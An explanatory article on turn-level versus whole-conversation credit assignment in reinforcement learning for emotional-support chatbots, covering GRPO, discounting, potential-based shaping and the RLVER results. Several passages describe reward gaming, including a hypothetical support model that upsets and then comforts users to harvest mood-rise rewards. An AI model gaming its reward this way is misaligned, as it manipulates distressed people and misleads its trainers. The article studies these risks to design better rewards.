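# Turn-level versus whole-conversation credit assignment in emotional-support reinforcement learning

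## What is reinforcement learning for emotional support, and what is credit assignment?

Reinforcement learning for emotional support trains a language model to comfort and help people in distress. The model practises in whole conversations, usually with a second language model playing the distressed person, and a score tracks how that simulated person feels. Training then makes the kinds of reply that went with good scores more likely. But a conversation contains many replies, and often there is only one score for all of them. Credit assignment means deciding which replies to credit or blame for the score. This matters because one reply may soothe the person at once while a question may help only four turns later, so how good each looks can depend on when the person's feelings are measured.

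An emotional support conversation is a multi-turn dialogue in which a supporter tries to help a distressed person feel and cope better. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) defined this as a task for dialogue systems in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. The person has a problem and a negative emotion, whose intensity is rated from 1 to 5. The supporter knows none of this beforehand and succeeds if the intensity is lower at the end. The task is meant to reflect the support that friends and peers give each other.

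For this task they built ESConv, a dataset of 1,053 conversations between crowdworkers. Each supporter message is labelled with one of eight strategies, such as question, reflection of feelings, or affirmation and reassurance. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) reports that the version now in use has 1,300 conversations. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) stresses a limit of the dataset, which is that the supporters were peers who had passed a training tutorial, not professional or crisis counsellors.

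For ESConv, Liu and colleagues adapted the psychologist Clara Hill's model of helping, which runs from exploration through insight to action. They replaced insight with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's feelings and behaviour is risky for an inexperienced supporter. For the same reason they dropped the skill Hill calls challenging, which means pointing out discrepancies or irrational beliefs, so ESConv has no label for it. Questions make up about a fifth of the supporters' messages.

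The dataset also contains two kinds of ratings. Help-seekers rated the supporter's messages after every two new ones, and they rated their own distress before and after the whole conversation. Average distress fell from 4.04 to 2.14, though some of that drop is due to selection, since a decrease of at least one point was one of the criteria for keeping a conversation. A trainer could build a reward from either kind of rating.

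### The training loop

In reinforcement learning the model in training goes by the name of policy: a rule for choosing the next reply from the dialogue so far. The set-up of Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, is a fairly typical one. It borrows its simulated user from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. One pass goes like this:

1. A scenario fixes who the simulated user is. It supplies a persona, a background event, a goal for the conversation, a hidden intention (wanting only to vent, say) and a starting emotion score. The simulated user opens the conversation.
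2. The policy reads the dialogue so far and writes a reply.
3. The simulated user, itself a large language model, reasons through a fixed series of questions about how this reply would affect this particular person. It outputs a new emotion score between 0 and 100, along with the "inner thoughts" that justify the change.
4. A second round of reasoning starts from the new score and produces what the person would say next. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the simulated user reaches its emotional goal, the score drops to zero, or ten turns have gone by.
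5. The training program computes a reward. Wang and colleagues take the last emotion score and divide it by 100.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that replies from well-rewarded conversations become more probable and replies from badly rewarded ones less so.

The loop then repeats with the slightly changed policy. Wang and colleagues used 500 such scenarios. The policy receives only the text of the dialogue, not the emotion score or the hidden intention. No person in distress takes part, so here and in most of this literature, "the user feels better" means that a language model has assigned a higher emotion score.

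The schemes differ at step 5. The simulator has produced an emotion score after every reply, so the trainer can use the earlier scores as well as the last one.

### Reward, return and advantage

Write $r_t$ for the reward that the reply at turn $t$ receives. The return from turn $t$ is the sum of that reward and all later ones, with the later ones shrunk:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

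The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a question at turn 3 does nothing for the person's mood at first but leads to a 10-point rise at turn 8. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses $\gamma = 0.95$ for emotional support. With that value, the rise adds 7.7 points to the question's return. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it adds 0.3 points, and with $\gamma = 0$ it adds nothing, because only the immediate reward counts.

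Most chat-model training doesn't require choosing a discount factor. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives $\gamma = 1$ as the usual setting, because this training treats a complete answer as a single action, so there are no later rewards to discount. The choice matters once there are several turns.

A return of 60 is good or bad only by comparison. The advantage supplies the comparison:

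$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the dialogue so far and $a$ is the reply. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after giving that reply, and $V(s)$ is the return to expect from that point on average, over all the replies the policy might have given. The update to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is then proportional to

$$A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives reply $a$. The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes the reply more likely. A positive advantage moves the policy that way, a negative one moves it back, and the size of the advantage sets how hard it pushes.

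If every score lies between 0 and 100 and the average is not subtracted, training pushes up the probability of every reply the policy tries, with a bigger push for the good ones. Subtracting a baseline, such as an average, that depends only on the dialogue so far makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected direction.

### PPO and GRPO

An algorithm has to estimate $V(s)$ because its true value is unknown. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a value function to predict the return from any point. The advantage is the sampled result minus that prediction. PPO also limits each update. Once an action has become about 20 percent more or less likely than it was before the update, in the direction its advantage favours, changing its probability further in that direction doesn't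 improve the objective.

For a language model the value function is typically a second network about as large as the policy, which is expensive and hard to train well. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's limit on updates but does away with that network. The policy produces several outputs from the same starting point, a scorer rates each one, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

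$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

For example, a policy might play through the same scenario four times and get final emotion scores of 20, 50, 60 and 90. These scores have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 25.

| Conversation | Final score | Difference from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −35 | −1.4 |
| B | 50 | −5 | −0.2 |
| C | 60 | +5 | +0.2 |
| D | 90 | +35 | +1.4 |

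Training makes the replies in D much more likely and those in A much less likely, and barely changes the likelihood of those in B and C. Each advantage depends on the other scores in the group. Conversation C would have had a negative advantage if the other three had scored 80. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, so final scores of 53.6, 54.8, 55.2 and 56.4 would produce the same four advantages, even though the simulated user ended up feeling practically the same each time. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

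DeepSeekMath sampled a group of 64 answers to each math question. Dialogue studies tend to use smaller groups, presumably because each member requires a whole conversation with a second model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used groups of four, as did *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a paper on dialogue agents that must decide when to ask for clarification.

### The credit assignment problem

In the standard form of GRPO for dialogue, every word the policy wrote in conversation D gets the same advantage of +1.4. Suppose D had ten replies. The second was a question that helped the person get to what was really wrong, the sixth was a platitude that set the conversation back for a while, and the other eight were fine. Training reinforces the platitude as much as the question. Similarly, conversation A may have started well and gone wrong at the eighth reply, but its good early replies still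 get an advantage of −1.4.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* acknowledges that its own method gives a useful question and a redundant one the same advantage if they occur in the same conversation. *EIBench* (2026) raises the same objection to standard GRPO for emotional dialogue, since one conversation can contain turns that improve the user's state and turns that worsen it, and the final reward does not distinguish between them. *UserRL* (2025) observes that, for interactive agents in general, some turns explore, others solve part of the problem, and later ones may settle the outcome.

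*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and defines it as using a finite amount of experience to learn how much an action influences an outcome.

The word "finite" matters in that definition because, with enough data, giving every reply the whole conversation's score works on average. A platitude will appear in both good and bad conversations, so its undeserved credit eventually averages out. In the standard theory, multiplying each action's gradient by the total reward gives the same expected update as multiplying it by only the rewards that came afterwards, because a reply cannot change what preceded it. (GRPO departs from this slightly because it divides by the standard deviation.) However, using the total reward makes the updates noisier. *From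 Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. By the same rough arithmetic, it would be about ten times weaker in a support conversation of ten turns. Training can still work under these conditions, as Wang and colleagues found with RLVER, where models trained on only the final emotion score improved.

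Scoring each reply only by its immediate effect gives a much clearer signal but ignores the reply's later effects. If a question makes the person feel worse for two turns and better for the next six, this method scores it as a bad reply, and collecting more conversations will not correct the error.

### Why dialogue is harder than mathematics

Applying the group comparison to each reply separately does not solve the problem. The four third replies, for example, can't be ranked against each other to assign credit because they respond to different conversations.

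When a model solves a mathematics problem, every answer it samples responds to the same question. The answers diverge within a line or two, but only because of the model's own choices. To check whether a particular step helped, a researcher can return to that point in the solution, sample a few continuations, and count how many reach the right answer. Several methods in Zhang's survey do roughly this.

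In a conversation, the person's next message depends on what the policy just said. Suppose the person opens by saying they have lost their job. In one sampled conversation, the policy asks what happened, and the person describes a manager who had been hostile for months. In another, the policy says how awful that must be, and the person says they have not told their family. From then on, the two conversations are about different things. If the policy's second reply earns 8 points in one and 3 in the other, the gap may reflect the messages it was responding to more than the replies themselves. The four conversations can still be compared as wholes because they share an opening, but not turn by turn after the first reply.

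Zhang, Sun and colleagues make this divergence the starting point of MICA. Methods that compare actions taken from the same state work when states recur, but in emotional support the user's state at any turn depends on everything the model has already said. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports the same problem with agents that carry out tasks for users who write free text, where two runs almost never reach an identical history. Its agent keeps a short written record of what the task needs, what is still missing and how it is filling the gap, and the method treats turns with matching records as the same state. This is reasonable for a restaurant booking, but it is harder to see what would count as a matching record for someone who has just been bereaved.

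One could make the states match by branching into four alternative replies at every turn and playing every branch out to the end. Over ten turns, this would produce $4^{10}$, or about a million, conversations for a single scenario.

Two identical transcripts might represent different states, because the simulated user's emotion score and hidden intention are not in the text. Zhang's survey constructs an example in which the text, the action and the reward together are not enough to determine whether the action helped or harmed. A researcher can save a simulator's hidden state, return to it and try a different reply, but cannot do this with a real person.

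Every scheme for training on emotional-support conversations uses one or more of three kinds of reward. An immediate reward scores a reply's immediate effect, such as the change in the emotion score right after it. An end-of-dialogue reward is a single score for the finished conversation, shared by all its replies. A look-ahead reward scores a reply by how the conversation goes afterward, either by simulating the later turns or by using a trained model to predict how they will go.

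## How can the same conversation give different lessons under different rewards?

A model can learn either to comfort people or to ask them questions from the same two conversations, depending on how the trainer turns the emotion scores into a reward. In an invented example, a simulated user starts at an emotion score of 40 out of 100. A close friend has not invited them to her wedding, and they write that they have obviously never mattered to her. The model goes through this scenario twice. The table shows its replies, with the score after each one and the change in brackets.

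| Turn | Conversation A | Score | Conversation B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "That sounds so painful. Anyone would be hurt." | 55 (+15) | "When did the two of you last really talk?" | 38 (−2) |
| 2 | "You've been a good friend. You deserved better." | 60 (+5) | "So you stopped picking up while your father was ill?" | 45 (+7) |
| 3 | "It makes sense that you're still upset." | 60 (0) | "You say you never mattered. But she drove three hours to his funeral." | 65 (+20) |
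| 4 | "I'm here for as long as you want to talk." | 60 (0) | "Could she think you were the one who ended it?" | 80 (+15) |

In conversation A, the model soothes the user, which helps immediately, but then progress stalls. In conversation B, the model explores the user's situation for two turns and then challenges the user's belief that the friend never cared. Both opening replies respond to the same message, so a trainer can compare them fairly.

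By immediate change, A's opening reply earns +15 and B's earns −2. Training on that difference makes sympathy more likely and the question less likely. The return also counts the later changes. Without discounting it comes to 15 + 5 = 20 for A and −2 + 7 + 20 + 15 = 40 for B, so now the question wins. With a discount factor of 0.95 it still wins:

$$G_A = 15 + 0.95 \cdot 5 \approx 19.8$$

$$G_B = -2 + 0.95 \cdot 7 + 0.95^2 \cdot 20 + 0.95^3 \cdot 15 \approx 35.6$$

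With a discount factor of 0.5 the returns are 17.5 and 8.4, and sympathy is ahead again. The preference flips near 0.71.

The end-of-dialogue reward is 60 for A and 80 for B, and all four of B's replies get equal credit for the higher score. If these two conversations made up a whole GRPO group, every reply in B would get an advantage of +1 and every reply in A would get −1. Training would reinforce the question that lowered the score by two points as much as the challenge that raised it by twenty, and would discourage A's sympathetic opening even though it produced the biggest gain in that conversation.

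A trainer could also add up the emotion scores themselves instead of the changes. This counts the whole conversation too, with no discounting, and yet it favours A:

| Credit for the first reply | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate change | 15 | −2 | A |
| Return of changes, discount 0.5 | 17.5 | 8.4 | A |
| Return of changes, discount 0.95 | 19.8 | 35.6 | B |
| Return of changes, undiscounted | 20 | 40 | B |
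| End-of-dialogue score | 60 | 80 | B |
| Sum of emotion levels, undiscounted | 235 | 228 | A |

These results depend on the example's assumption that B's scores dip first and rise later. If B had gone 38, 42, 48, 52, A would have won under every scheme in the table. If B's question had raised the score to 60 and the later scores had stayed the same, B would have won under every scheme. The schemes disagree only when a reply's immediate and later effects are opposite, and whether people in distress follow the dip-then-gain pattern is an empirical question.

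The example also overstates how well the return identifies causes. B's opening question gets 40 points of credit because later turns went well, but the challenge at turn 3 might have worked just as well after a sympathetic opening. Only averaging over many conversations can show whether the question helped. Even then, the average measures the question's value only under this policy. If a policy asks good questions but doesn't use the answers, the questions will earn poor returns.

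### Why it matters what the trainer adds up

A sum of levels counts an early gain again at every later turn. A's 15 points arrive at turn 1 and therefore count four times, while B's last 15 points count once. So a long horizon is not enough to give the patient conversation the higher sum. The result also depends on when the conversations end. If both ran for one more turn with no change in score, the sums would be 295 for A and 308 for B.

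Summing levels rewards keeping the person feeling as well as possible throughout the conversation, which might be a reasonable goal for someone in acute distress. But four messages take only a few minutes, and it is hard to see why the person's feelings during those minutes should outweigh how they feel when they leave.

Rewarding levels does more harm when the trainer scores each reply by the level after it. A's third reply earns 60 even though it changes nothing, while B's second reply raises the level by seven points and earns only 45. In MICA, Zhang and colleagues object to level rewards because a weak reply can score well because of the turns before it. Their training runs did better when the rewards were based on changes in level.

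There is evidence from mathematics that summing the ratings of individual steps can ruin a training run. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a second model to rate each step of a solution during training. When they summed the ratings, as is usual, training collapsed almost at once. Steps that contained only thinking about the problem got high ratings and faulty solution steps got low ones, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them. The total could also grow with the number of steps. Crediting each step with the lowest rating still to come, instead of the sum, fixed much of this. Models trained that way matched models trained on correct final answers, with about 30 percent as many training steps.

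That remedy would not suit the wedding example, because a two-point dip doesn't ruin a conversation the way one wrong step can ruin a proof. The lowest change is 0 in A and −2 in B, so A would rank higher.

### The telescoping identity

Changes behave differently from ratings and levels because they cancel. Write $e_0$ for the starting score and $e_t$ for the score after reply $t$. The undiscounted changes from reply $t$ to the last reply $T$ add up to

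$$(e_t - e_{t-1}) + (e_{t+1} - e_t) + \dots + (e_T - e_{T-1}) = e_T - e_{t-1}$$

Over the whole conversation, the total is the final score minus the initial score, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. This is called a telescoping sum.

Both conversations started at 40, so ranking their opening replies by undiscounted return gives the same order as ranking the conversations by final score. Later replies still get different amounts of credit. The returns for B's four replies are 40, 42, 35 and 15, and those for A's are 20, 5, 0 and 0. A's last two replies get no credit because they did not raise the score.

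The identity also means that a model cannot increase its total reward by adding unnecessary steps. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for this purpose in training search agents. It scores the transcript after every tool call by how predictable the transcript makes the correct answer, and rewards each call by the change in that score. Redundant searches can't inflate the total, because it depends only on the first and last scores.

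If a trainer adds up all the changes and gives the total to every reply, the result is an end-of-dialogue reward. The GRPO runs that Zhang and colleagues compare with MICA work this way. Their per-turn reward is the decrease in the user's distance from a fully supported state, and the sum of those decreases is the starting distance minus the final one. The starting distance is the same for the whole group, so only the final distance affects the comparison. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same simplification, so it needs to score only the finished response, not every sentence.

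With a discount factor below 1, the cancellation is incomplete. Rearranging the terms of the opening reply's return gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}(e_t - e_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}e_t + \gamma^{T-1}e_T - e_0$$

The weights on $e_1$ to $e_T$ add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the emotion scores after each reply, minus the starting score. With four turns and a discount factor of 0.5, the score after the first reply gets half the weight and the final score gets only an eighth, so A gets the higher return. With a discount factor of 0.95, the final score gets about 86 percent of the weight.

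The final level's share of the weight in the first reply's return shrinks as conversations get longer. Zhang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 and allow up to 15 turns for their smaller models and 30 for their larger ones. The final level has about 49 percent of the weight in a 15-turn conversation and about 23 percent in a 30-turn one. The rest goes to the levels at earlier turns, so even this fairly high discount factor gives some extra credit for relief that comes early.

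### When do per-turn rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Often a trainer has a reward that expresses the real goal but arrives late, and wants to add more frequent rewards as guidance. The agent may then learn to collect the added rewards and neglect the goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a well-known 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

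A support model could do the same if its trainer rewarded rises in mood and ignored falls. It could upset the user and then comfort them, twice, taking the mood score from 40 to 30, 50, 30 and 50. The model would be rewarded for 40 points of rises, though the score ends only 10 points higher than it started.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the trainer adds

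$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward. This is potential-based reward shaping. The discount factor inside $F$ makes the sum telescope even when later rewards count for less. Over $n$ moves from $s_0$ to $s_n$, the discounted additions come to $\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and nothing the agent does can change it.

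The shaping therefore lowers $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, and leaves the advantage unchanged. A poor potential may not speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best. The exception is rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that potential-based shaping still preserves the best policy if the potential changes during training, so a trainer can keep improving it.

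The potential must be zero at the end of the episode, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If those potentials stay in the sum, the endings are worth 1,000 and 110 without discounting, so the agent learns to prefer the one with no reward. In emotional support, a trainer might have a judge score whole conversations for how well the supporter understood the problem, and add mood changes as guidance. Unless the mood potential drops to zero at the end, the final mood becomes part of the goal too.

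When only the final mood matters, the trainer can reward the last reply with the final emotion score and use the current score as the shaping potential, which drops to zero when the conversation ends. Without discounting, the first three rewards in the wedding example are then the changes in emotion score at each turn. The fourth is $e_4 + 0 - e_3$, which is also the change at that turn. Rewarding each change without discounting is therefore equivalent to rewarding the final score with potential-based shaping, so it has the same best policy as rewarding the final score alone.

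With discounting, the guarantee holds only if every reward except the last is $\gamma e_t - e_{t-1}$. The returns for the first reply are then 11.4 for A and 28.6 for B at a discount factor of 0.95, and −32.5 and −30 at 0.5, so B's return is higher in both cases. Between conversations of equal length, the one with the higher final score has the higher return at any discount factor above zero. The flip near 0.71 therefore comes from discounting plain score changes.

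Zhang and colleagues discount plain changes in score without the discount correction used in potential-based shaping, so the theorem does not cover their reward, which they describe only as inspired by such shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own rewards also lack this correction, and warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A level reward is such a bonus, since another turn at a score of 60 adds 60 whatever the policy writes.

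### Why one change on its own is not enough

The guarantee applies to returns. If the trainer credits each reply only with its own change, nothing cancels, and the opening question in B keeps a credit of −2 however well the conversation goes afterwards.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that a trainer can spread an end reward over the steps of an episode in any way without changing the best policies, as long as the parts add up to the original total. Immediate credit is enough only if the split meets a much stricter condition, which is that the expected sum of future rewards is zero after every step. Each reward then equals the change in the expected final result. The emotion score in the example doesn't meet this condition, because 42 points are still to come after B's opening question.

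A forecast of the final score could give each reply credit immediately. Suppose that, in the invented example, the forecast is 68 before the first reply, then falls to 61 if the reply is the sympathetic one or rises to 76 if it is the question. The changes are −7 and +8, so the question earns more credit without waiting for turn 4. In reward-shaping terms, the forecast is the value function, used as the potential. But someone has to produce the forecast, and any error in it carries over into the credit.

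When a search agent runs a search, it may only get a list of links, and the correct answer becomes more predictable later, when the agent opens one of them. Tao and colleagues found that one-step credit can miss the value of such a search, so they credit each call with a discounted average of the change in predictability at that call and the next few. The credits then no longer telescope exactly to the total change. Similarly, the value of a question in a support conversation depends on what the supporter does with the answer.

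*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds its forecast from the sampled runs. A state's potential is the average return over every visit to it across all the runs in the group, and each action's advantage is based on the one-step change in potential. A useful action in a failed run can then earn credit if successful runs passed through the state it led to. *PGPO* notes that the shaping guarantee does not hold when potentials are used as a training signal instead of being added to the reward. The method also requires runs to return to the same states, which almost never happens in emotional conversations.

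### The price of a long horizon

The immediate change still gives the clearer signal, because a return also includes random variation from every later turn, such as how the simulated user reacted and which replies the policy sampled.

Suppose that, when the policy repeats the wedding scenario with the same kinds of reply, the change at each turn varies around the values in the example with a standard deviation of 8 points, independently of the other turns. The first reply's immediate change then has a standard deviation of 8, its return over four turns has one of 16, and its return over ten turns has one of about 25. If the variation follows a bell curve and a trainer compares one conversation of each type, the results are:

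| Credit for the first reply | Average lead | How often a single pair shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate change | 17 points for A | 93% |
| Undiscounted return, four turns | 20 points for B | 81% |
| Undiscounted return, ten turns (no further gains on average) | 20 points for B | 71% |

The immediate change favours the soothing reply (A) more consistently than the ten-turn return favours the exploring one (B). With 25 pairs instead of one, the ten-turn return would put B ahead more than 99 percent of the time, but the immediate change would put A ahead even more reliably than before. This is the trade-off between bias and variance. More data averages out the noise in a return, but it only makes a biased measure give the wrong answer more consistently. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) consider bias the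 worse problem because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

An end-of-dialogue score and the undiscounted return are equally noisy for the first reply. For the fourth, the score has a standard deviation of 16, compared with 8 for the return, because the score also includes random variation from the first three turns.

Some noise can cancel instead of building up. If a judge misreads the user's mood at turn 2, the error raises one of the two adjacent mood changes and lowers the other by the same amount. These effects cancel in an undiscounted return from turn 1, but the immediate change at turn 2 includes the whole error.

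A discount factor below 1 reduces both the noise and the real effects from later turns. Schulman and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a discount factor $\gamma$ loses little if a reply's effects fade within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns. That is 20 turns at 0.95 and 2 turns at 0.5. In the four-turn example, lowering the factor from 1 to 0.95 cuts the noise by about 7 percent but B's lead by about 21 percent, which makes the comparison less reliable. Discounting helps when most of what happens later has little to do with the reply.

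Their own method adds a second control. It starts from the one-step surprise, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage uses the actual reward for one step and relies on the learned value function for everything after it. With $\lambda = 1$, the later value estimates cancel, leaving the actual return minus a baseline. Lowering $\lambda$ introduces bias only if the value function is wrong, but lowering $\gamma$ introduces bias even if the value function is perfect.

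Schulman and colleagues got their best results on a simulated two-legged robot with discount factors of 0.99 to 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found the one-step version too biased to work well. Those episodes ran for up to 2,000 steps, so these values are weak evidence for what would work in a ten-turn conversation. GRPO has no value function and therefore no $\lambda$ to adjust, so its users manage the trade-off mainly through the discount factor and the choice of what to reward.

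## What happens when only the end of the conversation is rewarded?

A model can learn a lot from one score at the end of each conversation. The fullest example is RLVER (Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Emotion Rewards), which Wang and colleagues at Tencent released in July 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their training raised the average final emotion score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with no special training in emotional support. The model also shifted from offering solutions toward praise and empathy. Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with any other reward timing, so it is hard to say how much of that shift comes from rewarding the end.

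### How the simulated user works

RLVER's simulated user comes from Zhang and colleagues' SAGE framework. A language model writes each user's profile in advance. It starts from a few random seeds, such as personality keywords and things the person might say to a friend, and generates a persona with a job, habits and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story, including the conflict and the solutions the person has already tried. The user's open goal is a heart-to-heart talk, and there is also a hidden intention, which the simulator may hint at but must not reveal.

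The hidden intention largely determines what earns reward, because the background story includes rules, based on that intention, for which replies raise this user's score and which lower it. RLVER's 500 training users have eight intentions between them:

| What the user secretly wants | Training users |
|---|---|
| To hear that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Help to reflect on themselves and grow | 66 |
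| A critical analysis of the problem | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| Someone to listen while they vent | 63 |
| To understand why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

Exactly half of them want reflection, analysis or advice.

Each reply can raise or lower the score by at most 10 points. The score combines mood with engagement in the conversation, so it doesn't measure distress alone. The user says thank you and goodbye when the score reaches 100, and leaves if it falls below 10.

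In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user with a score of 40 said they went to lots of events but something always felt missing. GPT-4o gave a short, understanding reply that ended by asking what the missing piece might be, and the score rose to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling at length to gaps in its own knowledge base, and the score fell to 30.

The 10-point limit makes it hard to recover from a slow start. A user who starts at 40 needs at least six replies to reach 100. If the supporter opens with two questions that each lower the score by 2 points, it then needs seven replies that earn the full 10 points, for a total of nine. Wang and colleagues give the maximum length as ten turns in their main text but eight in their list of settings. With eight, this supporter could reach only 96. The limit also rules out the 20-point gain in the wedding example, where a single challenge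 changed how the person saw everything.

Zhang and colleagues checked the simulator by asking four people to read 100 dialogue excerpts and judge whether the user's emotion score should go up or down. The simulator's changes matched their judgments 85.3 percent of the time on average, and the four people agreed with each other 78.5 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that the score usually moves in a plausible direction after a single reply. The check didn't test the size of the moves, or whether a high final score means that a real person would leave feeling better.

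Scores also depend on which language model runs the simulator. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o, the tested models' average score rose from 46.5 to 64.8, and spot checks found that GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" RLVER uses DeepSeek-V3, the strictest of the four simulators they tried.

### What exactly did RLVER reward?

RLVER rewards the final emotion score, as described earlier, but one sentence in the paper conflicts with this. Wang and colleagues write that the reward at each turn "directly uses the instantaneous emotion score", which would reward the level of emotion at each turn. But their descriptions of the experiments and the training loop both give the final score as the reward for the entire dialogue. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, also used only the final score when they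 retrained a model in RLVER's environment. The sentence about instantaneous scores is probably either a mistake or a description of scores that the simulator records but the training doesn't use.

Wang and colleagues trained models with PPO and with GRPO, each with and without a thinking step. In the thinking versions, the model reasons about how to respond before every reply, and it gets zero reward if it doesn't put this reasoning between the required tags. PPO sampled one conversation per scenario and GRPO sampled four.

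### How much did the scores improve?

The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, uses 100 new scenarios with the same eight hidden intentions. The chit-chat test uses conversations about everyday topics instead of emotional problems. A conversation succeeds if the user's score reaches 100 and fails if it ends below 10.

| Model | Sentient score | Success | Failure | Chit-chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
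| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| PPO, no thinking | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, no thinking | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |

The best of these models came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4 and was among the leaders on this benchmark in mid-2025. The best model's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. The models improved less than half as much in chit-chat as in emotional support, so much of what they learned seems specific to talking with people who have a problem, or to this way of simulating them.

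The improvement over the untrained model is far too large to be luck, but the differences between the trained models are less certain. Wang and colleagues give one score for each combination, and with 100 scenarios, chance could easily produce a gap of 42 successes to 34. Random variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained two models with the same settings and different random seeds, one changed about twice as much as the other on their main measure. Chance is less likely to explain the 17.5 points that thinking adds under PPO, but PPO without thinking suffered what Wang and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse during training, so a rerun might narrow the gap.

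In *Can You Break RLVER?*, Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the models on simulated users who gaslight, escalate or demand unconditional validation. The PPO model with thinking averaged 0.963 out of 1, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, and none of its conversations collapsed. However, on a separate measure, it tracked the user's emotional state no better than the untrained model did. The untrained model's 0.761 is also far above the 13 out of 100 it scored on another benchmark, which suggests that these difficult users were easier to please.

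### What did the models learn to do?

All four models moved from a solution-centred style to an empathic one. Wang and colleagues placed each model on a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy). The untrained model was below −3, while the thinking models reached +4.08 with PPO and +3.92 with GRPO.

A language model chose these positions after reading summaries of why each tested model's conversations had succeeded or failed, along with counts of the strategies that model used. Its instructions define the empathic end as prioritising emotional validation, so a high position means that the tested model validates people more. The scale doesn't distinguish deep understanding from simple agreement.

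The strategy counts, based on DeepSeek-V3's labels for each reply, are consistent with this. In the PPO model with thinking, the measure of "deep empathy" rose about eightfold during training, and praise also became more common. Advice and problem analysis stayed rare, although half of the training users wanted reflection, analysis or advice. Wang and colleagues don't plot questions, even though SAGE's list of strategies includes five kinds, so their results can't show whether training on the end score made the models explore more or less.

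Wang and colleagues also measured each strategy's contribution as the average change in the emotion score right after a reply that used it. Advice went from lowering the score by about 4 points to raising it slightly in the PPO model with thinking, which they take as a sign that the model learned when and how to give it. That seems plausible, but the measure misses any benefit that came later.

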